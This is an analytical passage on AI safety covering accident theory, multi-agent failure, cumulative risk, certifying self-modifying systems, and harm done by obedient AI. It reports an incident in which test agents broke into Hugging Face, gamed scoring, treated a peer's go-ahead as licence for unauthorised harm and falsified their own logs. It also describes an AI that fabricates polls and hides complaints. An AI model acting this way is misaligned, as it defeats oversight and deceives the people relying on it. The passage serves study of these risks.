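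Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He found a long series of near misses, although the absence of any accidental nuclear war had made these weapons look like a success for high reliability theory. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba towards Florida. A test tape was simulating a launch just as a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two.

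In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland. The bomber was on a patrol that watched the radar station in case an attack destroyed it. If one of the bombs had caused a nuclear explosion, American commanders could have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, as they would have in a Soviet attack. Sagan thought the evidence favoured Perrow. A defender of high reliability could reply that other layers of protection held every time, although we can't tell from near misses alone how much of that was luck.

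The airline record is harder for a pessimist to explain, because passengers' risk of death fell by a factor of about 39 while aircraft became more complex. *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–1977, compared with one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

The airline accident rate fell even though airlines kept adding safeguards, some of which caused new problems. Collision-avoidance devices tell the pilots of two converging aircraft which should climb and which should descend. In 2002, over southern Germany, a device told one crew to climb just after a controller had told them to descend. They obeyed the controller, the other crew obeyed their own device and also descended, and 71 people died. Regulators then clarified that pilots must follow the device. As Perrow would expect,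 the safeguard had created a new kind of accident, but a rule about the interaction between devices and controllers could prevent a repeat, which is consistent with Leveson's view.

### How to test Perrow's claim

Perrow called such accidents "inevitable" but set no time limit. If a plant has a one in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, the chance over a 40-year life is about 0.4 percent. Over 100,000 years it is more than 99.99 percent. An accident is inevitable in the long run at any plant whose annual risk stays above zero, but the plant will probably close first. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues that makes this point and concludes that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes". Perrow didn't mean that such accidents are frequent, and he compared them to death, which is normal although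 each person dies only once.

A testable version of the claim would need a rate of system accidents. Researchers could ask several people to score each system's complexity and coupling without knowing its accident record. They would need to check that the scores agree because, as Williams and Yampolskiy note, a process that looks complex to a beginner can look simple to an experienced operator. They could then count an accident as a system accident only if the designers' written hazard analysis had missed the interaction that caused it.

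Perrow's theory would predict more system accidents per hour of operation in complex, tightly coupled systems than in other systems with similar hazards and safety budgets. A stronger version would predict that the rate eventually stops falling however much people spend on safety. If the rate kept falling as quickly as in simpler systems, that would count against his theory. Researchers could test his claim about safeguards by comparing similar plants that added the same safety device in different years.

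In *Evidence of an Interaction Involving Complexity and Coupling as Predicted by Normal Accident Theory* (2007), Frederick Wolf and Paul Sampson tested part of Perrow's theory at American oil refineries, and their results supported it. But a link between complexity, coupling and accidents shows only that these properties raise the risk, which Leveson also accepts.

### Rating an AI system before it fails

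Williams and Yampolskiy turn these ideas into a checklist for AI. An analyst first lists everything the AI system can affect, since a controller in a chemical plant affects a valve, the flow through it and the reaction downstream. For each of these, the analyst rates coupling and complexity and reads the risk of a system accident from a table:

| Coupling | Simple interactions | Moderate | Complex |
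|---|---|---|---|
| High | medium | high | catastrophic |
| Medium | low | medium | high |
| Low | low | low | medium |

The analyst also estimates whether a person could intervene in time. This depends on how quickly the system's outputs take effect, how much of its state operators can see, how often they look, and whether they can correct a fault. If outputs take effect very quickly and operators can see little of the system's state or rarely check it, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend a separate monitor. If operators can't easily correct the system or take it offline, they recommend a backup that doesn't use AI.

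The system that runs power, payments and hospital referrals in forty countries would do badly on almost every measure. It acts within seconds, few people can follow its reasoning, and nobody can switch it off without interrupting services. Its high coupling and complex interactions put it in the "catastrophic" cell. Under the checklist, it therefore needs a conventional backup and staff who know how to use it. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that operators lose skill and attention as automation increases, so a backup that nobody practises with may not help much.

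They also recommend adding centralised control around a risky component to reduce complexity. But they report Perrow's view that centralisation tightens coupling, so this advice may replace one source of risk with another. They don't test whether their scores predict accidents. In one case study, they judged that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. They later added a note that a similar robot had become tangled in the hair of someone asleep on the floor, who needed help from paramedics.

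### When AI systems interact

The checklist mostly treats one AI system at a time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure that can occur when several interact. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal fail to work together. Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach a worse outcome than they could have reached by cooperating. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when pricing programs keep prices high instead of competing.

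Hammond and colleagues tested miscoordination using two language models that controlled simulated cars. They trained one to move right for an emergency vehicle, following American practice, and the other to move left, following what they describe as Indian practice. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Either rule would have worked if both cars had followed it.

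The models were versions of GPT-3.5, which is now old, and they had no chance to agree on a rule. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, except where agents must decide in a split second or communication requires too many resources. They are less hopeful about conflict, because greater capability could make it worse and even aligned agents may serve people who want different things.

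A feedback loop can also cause harm without any broken part. Imagine that two hospital networks and a small clinic buy the same drug. Each network needs 60 doses a week and the clinic needs 10, but the supplier has only 104, so it divides them in proportion to the orders. Each network has an AI system that orders more when deliveries fall short. If the supplier delivered a fraction f of last week's order, the system orders

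60/f

this week. The clinic always orders 10.

| Week | Each network orders | Share delivered | Each network gets | The clinic gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 80% | 48.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 75 | 65% | 48.8 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 92 | 53% | 49.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 316 | 16% | 51.2 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1,441 | 3.6% | 51.8 | 0.4 |

The networks gain about four doses each, and the clinic loses nearly all of its doses. Testing one system on its own would give little warning of this, because if the other network always ordered 60, the system's orders would settle at about 95 and it would receive exactly the 60 doses it needs.

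The supplier could prevent this by not counting orders above a buyer's documented need, which would give everyone 80 percent. This is the kind of constraint Leveson has in mind. Even if nobody thought of it beforehand, someone would probably notice the growing orders within a few weeks. If the systems ordered every second, they would reach week 20 of the table in about 20 seconds.

Something similar happened on American financial markets on 6 May 2010. According to the regulators' joint report, an investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute. That is normally a cautious rule, because a busy market can absorb more sales. But fast trading programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster. Prices fell sharply within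 minutes and began to recover only after an automatic five-second pause in trading stopped the fall. The exchange disputed how much that one seller mattered. Still, the pause is good evidence for loosening the coupling, since it worked without anyone understanding the cause first.

### One model used everywhere

If many countries rely on copies of one model, the copies can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose that each of forty countries has a 1 percent chance a year of losing its AI-run grid for a day. With forty unrelated systems, the chance that ten or more countries lose power in the same year is less than one in 100 billion. If one shared model is the only cause of failure, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all forty lose power on the same day. The average number of failures is 0.4 a year in both cases, but a country that loses power alone can import electricity and borrow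 engineers from the others, which is impossible when all forty lose power together.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million machines. These were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but they included some at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurance firm, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

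CrowdStrike's own analysis found that one piece of its software expected 21 values and another supplied 20. Earlier tests had missed this because they never required the program to check the last value. The outage was only partly a system accident, because the program also lacked a check that would have prevented the crash. It is better evidence of the danger of sending one change everywhere at once. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the roughly 8.5 million affected machines and waited, the file might have crashed about 85,000 of them.

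Recovery was slow because it partly depended on the machines that had failed. Many crashed on every restart before they could download the corrected file, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Some also needed recovery keys for their encrypted disks, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that were also down.

A planetary-scale AI system could create the same dependence in more places. Engineers might need the model to find the fault in its own software, and the companies that deliver spare parts might need it to plan their routes. Electricity companies prepare for a similar problem by keeping some generators that can start without power from the grid. An equivalent for AI would be older software, paper procedures and trained people, all able to work without the model. These are expensive to maintain, especially if the model has worked well for years.

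### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

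OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that achieved things together that they couldn't have achieved alone, and that influenced one another's judgement. One agent hesitated because an action would do unauthorised harm. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part.

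Some of the agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. METR found successful falsification, all of it minor, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. This is a serious problem for Leveson's approach, because a controller needs accurate feedback. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum essay named after Leveson's book, argues that AI differs from most other technology because a capable agent can deliberately interfere with the people and systems that oversee it.

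The incident is strong evidence that interactions among many agents can produce behaviour that OpenAI neither intended nor understood in time. But it doesn't show what risk remains under full safety methods, because OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses in its public products and wasn't monitoring the agents' written reasoning during these tests. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the setup it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. The agents also weren't working as designed, since they knowingly went outside their task.

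METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, so some details may be wrong. They established that a single agent set up the main message board, which suggests that larger groups are more likely to produce one. If each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of starting such a board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is about 86 percent. Safeguards that cut each agent's chance a hundredfold would lower this to about 2 percent, but with 2 million agents it would be about 86 percent again.

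## Risk that accumulates as time passes and systems change

Running an AI system for longer adds to the risk in much the same way as running more agents. Engineers describe this using the hazard rate, which is the chance that a given harm will happen in the next period, provided it hasn't happened yet. If the hazard rate is h₁ in the first year, h₂ in the second and so on, the chance of getting through T years without the harm is

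(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_T)

Suppose the hazard rate for a catastrophe is 0.1 percent every year. This figure is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true one for AI. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is about 90 percent over 100 years (0.999¹⁰⁰) and about 37 percent over 1,000 years, and it keeps falling toward zero after that. A 99 percent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 years would require a yearly risk of about one in 100,000.

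The long-run risk is much lower if the yearly risk keeps falling. If it starts at 0.1 percent and falls steadily, halving every ten years, the chance of the catastrophe ever happening is only about 1.5 percent, and nearly all of that risk comes in the first fifty years.

As long as no single year makes the catastrophe certain, the chance of avoiding it forever is above zero exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum. The sum can be infinite even if the yearly risk falls towards zero. For example, if the risk is 1 in 1,000 in the first year, 1 in 1,001 in the second, 1 in 1,002 in the third and so on, the chance of avoiding the catastrophe for n years is 999/(999 + n), which approaches zero as n grows.

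| Yearly risk | No catastrophe in 100 years | In 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent every year | 90% | 37% | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 1,001, and so on | 91% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 percent, halving every ten years | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The middle row has the same form as Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a system that has not yet failed. Someone whose only evidence of safety is the absence of failures will therefore lower their estimate of the risk every year, but too slowly for the yearly risks to add up to a finite total. Permanent safety requires some other reason for the risk to fall.

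The risk could also rise. If more powerful systems doubled it every ten years from the same starting point, a catastrophe would become more likely than not after about 57 years.

### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, believes that lasting control of a superintelligence is impossible. On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared such control to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". He repeated the comparison on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) and called for a permanent ban on building general superintelligence.

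In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2022) points out that nobody has proved that people can control highly capable AI. He says computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before they put resources into solving it. He accepts that a program that only plays tic-tac-toe is fully controllable, and focuses on what he considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He expects that people can make AI safer, but argues that "there is no such thing as partial safety" where humanity's existence is at stake.

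Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used several language models to extract the premises of arguments made on Fridman's podcast. Yampolskiy's argument, slightly rearranged, is:

1. AI systems will keep learning, modifying themselves and encountering hostile people.
2. Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever made to have no bugs for a hundred years or more.
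3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.
4. Formal verification can't provide complete certainty, especially for a system that modifies itself and can store some of its code elsewhere.
5. People get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.
6. Therefore nobody can guarantee permanent control.

Yampolskiy didn't state the premise about past software, but Koçak and colleagues inferred it from the rest of what he said.

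There is a good case that nobody can guarantee safety. But Fridman introduces Yampolskiy as making a much stronger claim, that the chance of AGI eventually destroying civilisation is above 99.99 percent. A risk that never reaches zero leads to near-certain catastrophe only if the yearly risks add up without limit. The premise about self-modification supports the stronger claim only if each new version adds about as much risk as the one before. The premises about bugs support it only if the rate at which serious bugs appear doesn't fall too quickly.

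They also treat every bug as a possible catastrophe. Fridman objected that making a system do something unintended is very different from making it kill billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that failures do limited damage today only because current systems have limited abilities, and that the damage will grow as those abilities do. His reply is a reason to expect the worst failures to become worse, but it doesn't show what share of failures will be that bad.

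Yampolskiy does give one reason to think the risk won't fall. He says defenders can keep up for a while, but the gap in intelligence will eventually become too large, and an attacker needs to find only one weakness. This is persuasive if people have to do the defending themselves, but less so if they have aligned AI systems as capable as the attacker. The AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block attempts at manipulation much as spam filters block unwanted email. Koçak and colleagues compare the two men's cases and find that they agree about what current AI can do and that human extinction is unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from failures.

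The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds. A perpetual motion machine is impossible because it would have to keep working without a supply of energy. A safety system can have electricity, spare parts and staff, and no known law of physics requires control to decay when people maintain it. *Designing for perpetual control*, a forum post that develops the comparison, acknowledges that a motion machine stops, whereas a learning machine would keep running and gradually stop doing what its builders intended. The post says that corrections wouldn't prevent this because of "complex evolutionary dynamics", but that claim needs a separate argument.

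The post also says that the relevant period is in practice hundreds of years. Over 500 years, a constant yearly risk of one in a million adds up to only 0.05 percent.

*Indefinite Survival through Backup Copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) showed that protection needn't be perfect, even over an unlimited period. Suppose each copy of a safety monitor has a 1 percent chance of failing in any year, the copies fail independently, and engineers replace failed copies at the end of each year. With two copies, the chance that both fail in the same year is one in 10,000. If the engineers add a third copy in year 10, a fourth in year 100, and another each time the system's age grows tenfold, the risk of all the copies failing in the same year adds up to about 0.1 percent over all future time. After a million years, the system would need only eight copies.

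This works only if the copies have no common cause of failure. If an event that disables every copy has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year, the chance of lasting a million years is at most about 37 percent, however many copies there are. Yampolskiy's argument therefore depends heavily on whether the yearly risk has a minimum above zero that no effort can lower.

Airline safety shows that the risk from a complicated technology can fall for decades. Passengers' risk of death per boarding halved about every nine years, on average, between the 1970s and 2020. However, airlines learned much of what they know about safety from crashes. AI developers would have to learn enough from smaller failures because, as Yampolskiy points out, nobody can learn from human extinction.

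### Why a certificate can expire

Even if engineers show that an AI system is safe today, the evidence may not apply later. Suppose that, based on five years of records of how people use power, they certify a system that sets electricity prices. If the next summer is hotter than any in the records, or the country connects its grid to a neighbour's, the certification does not cover the new conditions.

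An AI system can also change its own surroundings. A system that sets electricity prices, for example, might lower them at 2 a.m., when demand has always been low. If the owners of 2 million electric cars then set their chargers to start at that hour, the cars will draw 14 gigawatts at 7 kilowatts each, roughly the output of fourteen large power stations. The software has not changed since engineers approved it. They can test it again on the new pattern of demand, but any prices it sets in response will change the pattern again.

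Finally, the system itself may change. Developers retrain models, add tools and give agents memories that affect what they do next. An AGI that is good at programming could also rewrite its own code, possibly faster than anyone can check the changes.

### Certifying a system that rewrites itself

Gumbau Mezquita asks whether a checker could determine in advance that a system will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes any program and produces its next version. His theorem has four conditions:

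- Safety depends on what a program does, not on how someone wrote it.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- Two programs that behave identically have next versions that behave identically.
- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether its next version will have the same safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a property of a program's behavior, and some programs have that property while others don't.

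Gumbau Mezquita then claims that a checker couldn't do this even if it knew that the current program was safe. That doesn't follow, and his own example is a counterexample. In it, a program is safe if it produces an answer for every input, and the rule produces a next version that answers at most one input, so the next version is never safe. A checker that knew the current program was safe could always correctly predict that the next one wouldn't be. The difficulty in this example is finding out whether the *current* program is safe.

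The claim does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it answers a particular distress call, and each new version first carries out some other task exactly as the old version would. If the old version would never finish that task, the new version never answers the call. To predict this for every program, a checker would have to solve the halting problem, even if it were given the fact that every current version is safe.

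The theorem doesn't apply to rules that never make a safe program unsafe, so Gumbau Mezquita goes too far in concluding that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate, and that such systems are no longer general. He acknowledges that developers can avoid the theorem by restricting which modifications a system may make, though the system then loses some ability to improve itself. For example, an agent could learn new medical facts every day without being able to alter the software that limits which files it can open. Moon and Varshney's proof about such software covers any sequence of permitted requests, so it would remain valid if someone replaced the AI model.

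Developers could also require a proof of safety for each modification and reject any that lacks one. Like any reliable check, this would reject some safe improvements. Checking would also take time. If a system rewrites itself once a day and starts using the new code immediately, a six-hour check means it runs unchecked code for a quarter of the day. Developers could usually keep the old version running during the check to avoid interrupting the service, but a company that waits will improve its system more slowly than a competitor that doesn't.

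Gumbau Mezquita argues that having a second AGI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because certifying the supervisor would require a third AGI, and so on. His theorem about this assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself. A small, fixed program that checks proofs wouldn't modify itself, but it would be useful only for changes that someone can prove safe.

### Trusting a successor

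A self-improving system has to decide whether to trust its next version. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem using an agent that acts only when it can prove, within a formal system T, that the action meets its goal, which we can take here to be safety. The agent tries to build a successor that follows the same rule but is better at finding proofs.

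The agent can't examine each of the successor's future actions, since a more capable successor will do things that the agent can't predict. It therefore needs a general argument:

1. The successor will act only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The second step is the obstacle. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb proved that if a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. If T could prove the second step for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including dangerous ones. A T that doesn't prove falsehoods therefore can't prove the second step for every action, so the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

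The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system. Suppose T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ is T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄, which can trust one that uses T₃. But each generation has a weaker system than the last, and the agent that uses T₀ can't approve any successor in this way.

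Researchers have since found partial solutions. In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar made a proof-checking program accept steps like the second one by adding a strong assumption about infinite sets. To extend the method to systems that replace themselves, they needed an infinite series of such assumptions. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements instead of only proving them, and that learns to trust its own future probabilities. The algorithm is far too slow to use in practice, and trusting a system's future beliefs doesn't establish that the system will act safely.

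An agent's trust in its future versions can also cause problems if it is too strong. Suppose an agent's only task is to press a button at some point. Each day, it reasons that it can safely leave the job to tomorrow's version, which it trusts to make sure someone presses the button. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox.

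The Löbian obstacle applies to agents that require proof, and today's AI systems don't. Developers instead rely on tests when they replace one model with another, which leaves some doubt about each replacement, and that doubt accumulates. If each system has a 99.9 percent chance of producing a safe successor and there is a new one every month, the chance that all 1,200 successors over a century are safe is only about 30 percent. The risk is lower if people or later systems can find and correct earlier mistakes, or if each generation is better than the last at judging its successor.

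### Drift towards conditions people cannot survive

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry argue that mistakes in a self-sustaining AI system would accumulate in a particular direction. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material a system is made of. According to *Substrate Needs Convergence*, an introduction to the theory, it applies only to AI systems that form a fully self-sufficient machine ecosystem. That would include mines, chip factories and power stations that no longer need people. The argument has five steps:

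1. Such a system continually replaces its parts and changes its code, so new variants keep appearing.
2. Variants whose effects on the world happen to help them survive and multiply become more common, whether or not anyone intended this.
3. Machines and people need different conditions. For example, chips don't need oxygen and can tolerate a much wider range of temperatures than human bodies can.
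4. No control system can detect and correct all the effects of its own parts, because those effects are too numerous and the control system is made of such parts too.
5. Conditions on Earth will therefore drift towards what the machines need, until people can't survive.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. It doesn't require the AI to want anything harmful, and Ellen and Landry think it would happen even if the AI were aligned at first.

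One objection is that a capable, aligned system would notice the drift and stop it. A version raised in the discussion of *What if alignment is not enough*, a forum post about the theory, is that maintaining protections requires intelligence, so control should be *easier* for a superintelligence, and that the rest of the argument depends on such a system being unable to control its own parts. Ellen replies that a more intelligent system has more components, and that the number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of components. He and Landry accept that more intelligence usually improves control, but deny that it will always be enough.

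The fourth step requires more control than people need. A thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without tracking individual air molecules. Similarly, an AI system could measure oxygen, temperature and known poisons, and shut down whichever factories were making them worse. Ellen anticipates this and replies that people also depend on countless other conditions, some of which nobody would think to measure. That is possible, but a change large enough to kill everyone would probably make many people ill first. The system would then have a reason to look for the cause, if it was still aligned and the change wasn't sudden.

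Selection can also be slow. If a harmful variant starts as one machine in a million and multiplies 1 percent faster each year than the others, it would take about 1,400 years to become as common as they are. With a 10 percent advantage it would take about 145 years, which still leaves time for inspections. Checksums can also prevent most accidental variation in digital copying, because a good one detects practically every random error in a copied file. Ellen accepts that error correction works well for individual bits, but doubts that it works for a whole economy of learning machines, where many changes are deliberate and errors are much harder to define. This seems right, and it makes deliberate changes a more serious concern than copying errors.

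*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, another forum post, states the strictest version of the requirement. It says the barrier protecting people from the machines must be "perfect for all time", because one pinhole would let through something that destroys all organic life. This assumes that nobody could contain a breach. Even if nobody could, people would still have a good chance of surviving with an imperfect barrier, provided the yearly chance of a breach fell fast enough. Ellen and Landry give reasons to worry that this chance wouldn't fall, but they don't prove that a fall is impossible.

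### Whether safety measures make the eventual failure worse

If failure really is only a matter of time, delaying it might do harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, whose subtitle is *A Climb to Armageddon?*, make this argument using a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is 4 feet above the ground and asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb higher first, so it would be kinder to refuse. For AI, the argument has four premises:

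1. *Certain failure.* A safety failure will happen.
2. *Getting worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if people take safety measures than if they don't.
4. *Common decency.* People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this conclusion as a puzzle, since it is hard to accept but also hard to refute. They don't apply it to measures such as sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments don't become more dangerous over time. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

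Suppose, for example, that the damage an AI system can do doubles every ten years, from 1 unit today. Without safety measures, the system fails in year 10 and does 2 units of damage, but safety measures delay the failure until year 30, when it does 8 units.

Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Having fewer disasters isn't enough, since that only postpones the next one. In the example, if the yearly risk halves every ten years while the possible damage doubles, the expected damage stays about the same every year. The chance of ever having a failure is small, but the total expected damage still has no limit unless the harm a failure can do is limited. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that even human extinction may not be such a limit, because an AI system could do something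 worse, such as torturing people forever.

They give three reasons to doubt that safety can improve fast enough:

- *Bottlenecks.* Safety depends on programmers, regulators and physical switches, and there is a limit to how reliable these can be.
- *The perfection barrier.* Avoiding every disaster requires precision, whereas a powerful system can do damage almost at random. They compare this to darts, where hitting a bullseye a tenth the size of the board can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the board.
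- *Fluctuation.* Even if AI's ability to protect people keeps pace with its ability to harm them, harm may sometimes get ahead, and the later this happens, the more damage it does.

The bottlenecks matter most because they could keep the yearly risk from falling below some minimum. But several people or switches together can be more reliable than any one of them could be alone, as with the backup copies, unless they share a cause of failure. Cappelen and colleagues don't show that shared causes are likely enough to make failure certain.

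Others, whom Cappelen and colleagues call holists, reject the third premise's focus on the *first* failure. Some holists think the benefits of AI will outweigh even a final catastrophe, which Cappelen and colleagues consider too speculative to rely on. Others think people would learn more from a serious failure than from a mild one. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if withholding chalk is right for one climb, it is right for every later climb too. This works if each fall returns the climber to the ground, but AI developers usually keep their chips and their knowledge after a failure. If the developers in the example carry on without safety measures after the first failure, and the system fails again in years 20 and 30, the three failures do 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 units of damage. With safety measures, the system fails once and does 8 units.

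Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case. A terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be a larger one, but it is plainly the right thing to do. They reply that with AI the later disasters are less certain, and that an early one might frighten people into preventing them. This is reasonable, but the argument then depends on how governments and companies would respond to a disaster, which the premises don't establish.

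The remaining reply is mitigation, reducing the damage a failure does. It challenges the second premise, because a more powerful system might then do less harm when it fails. Cappelen and colleagues think that mitigation faces the same three obstacles, and that some damage, such as deaths, is irreversible. Mitigation might also make the timing of failures more variable without changing the average time, which can increase the average damage. For example, if damage grows with the square of the number of years, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while a failure equally likely to come in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average.

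They acknowledge that some measures could help with both problems. Handles fixed to the cliff make a fall less likely, and the climber can grab them to slow herself if she falls. Containment may be the closest equivalent for AI, since an agent that can reach only a few files has fewer ways to cause a disaster and can do less damage if it tries. But those limits have to stay in place as the agent becomes more capable. If developers respond to a good safety record by giving it access to more files, it could do more damage.

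## Harm from systems that do what they are asked

An agent with wide access can also do great damage without ever failing, if its instructions call for it. Suppose alignment has succeeded completely, so that every AI system always tries to do what its principal wants. There are still four ways for harm to happen:

- The principal wants harm.
- The principal wants something good but is wrong about how to get it.
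- Several principals want incompatible things, and their systems faithfully work against one another.
- Nobody wants the result, but people lose influence as AI systems take over their economic and political roles.

Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* lists four remaining dangers. The first is partial success, in which systems seem reliable enough to deploy and people discover the harmful exceptions too late. Complete success would rule this out, but not the other three: a literal arms race, governments that use AI to watch and control their citizens, and social upheaval if AI initially creates more losers than winners.

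### Principals who want harm

Shah and colleagues argue that AI could make deliberate harm easier by giving one person weapons expertise and the equivalent of a large workforce, and by helping that person avoid detection. It would also make attackers less dependent on other people. One person can use a car as a weapon today, but might be able to use a fleet once cars drive themselves.

The need for other people's help also limits what governments can do. Suppose 200 officers must carry out an unlawful order, and each independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all obey is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. If 200 copies of a faithful AI system replace the officers, all of them will obey. The calculation exaggerates the protection, because officers influence one another and many atrocities have had plenty of participants. But some refusals have mattered a great deal. Barak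 mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm, and Mark Felt, the FBI official who leaked information about Watergate. He doubts that any government would willingly deploy an AI system that behaved as they did.

Developers can train a system to refuse harmful requests from users, but this doesn't help if the developer wants to cause harm, or if a government that wants to cause harm takes control of the developer. Barak suggests that AI systems in government should put the constitution and other laws above an official's orders, and that the public should be able to request records of the systems' prompts and messages. These measures would obstruct an official who breaks the law, but they wouldn't prevent harm done under a cruel law that a legislature has passed.

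A system could instead refuse whatever it judges to be wrong. But then people would have to trust its judgement, and it could overrule a legitimate government as well as a dictator. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats this as a trade-off, since a misaligned AGI might take power for itself, while an aligned one can be misused. The problem is hardest for weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether an AI system that controls dangerous weapons could be allowed to disobey as people sometimes have. It suggests that if disobedience would be too risky, perhaps nobody should build the system.

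Barak believes that society can cope with malicious people controlling some AI systems if systems faithful to responsible people do the vast majority of the world's AI computing and defenders gain an advantage over attackers. The second condition is probably harder to meet. If responsible people control 99 percent of the computing, they have 99 times as much as everyone else. That may be plenty for finding and fixing software flaws, but it would not be enough to stop an engineered virus if stopping one takes 1,000 times as much effort as releasing it. Shah and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

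### Principals who are mistaken

A health minister who wrongly believes that a vaccine is dangerous might tell the AI system that orders medicines to stop ordering it. A faithful system would explain the evidence, which may be enough to change the minister's mind. If the minister insists, the system can obey and let people die, or refuse and in effect let its designers make health policy.

Shah and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI system puts its own judgement first. The system is helping to plan a city and decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike this but believes they would agree "if they knew better", so it invents polls that show support and hides the complaints. They classify this as misalignment. A system that always tried to do what its principal wanted wouldn't do this, but for the same reason it couldn't protect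 people from a principal who won't listen.

An AI system may also cause harm because neither it nor its user recognises the danger. Shah and colleagues worry that a system could develop a harmful technology this way. Their example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. If scientists had not already warned about it, a system might have created it for a researcher who also saw no danger. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, partly because ordinary safety engineering helps. That engineering is less reassuring in research, where the hazard may be new.

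### Faithful systems on opposite sides

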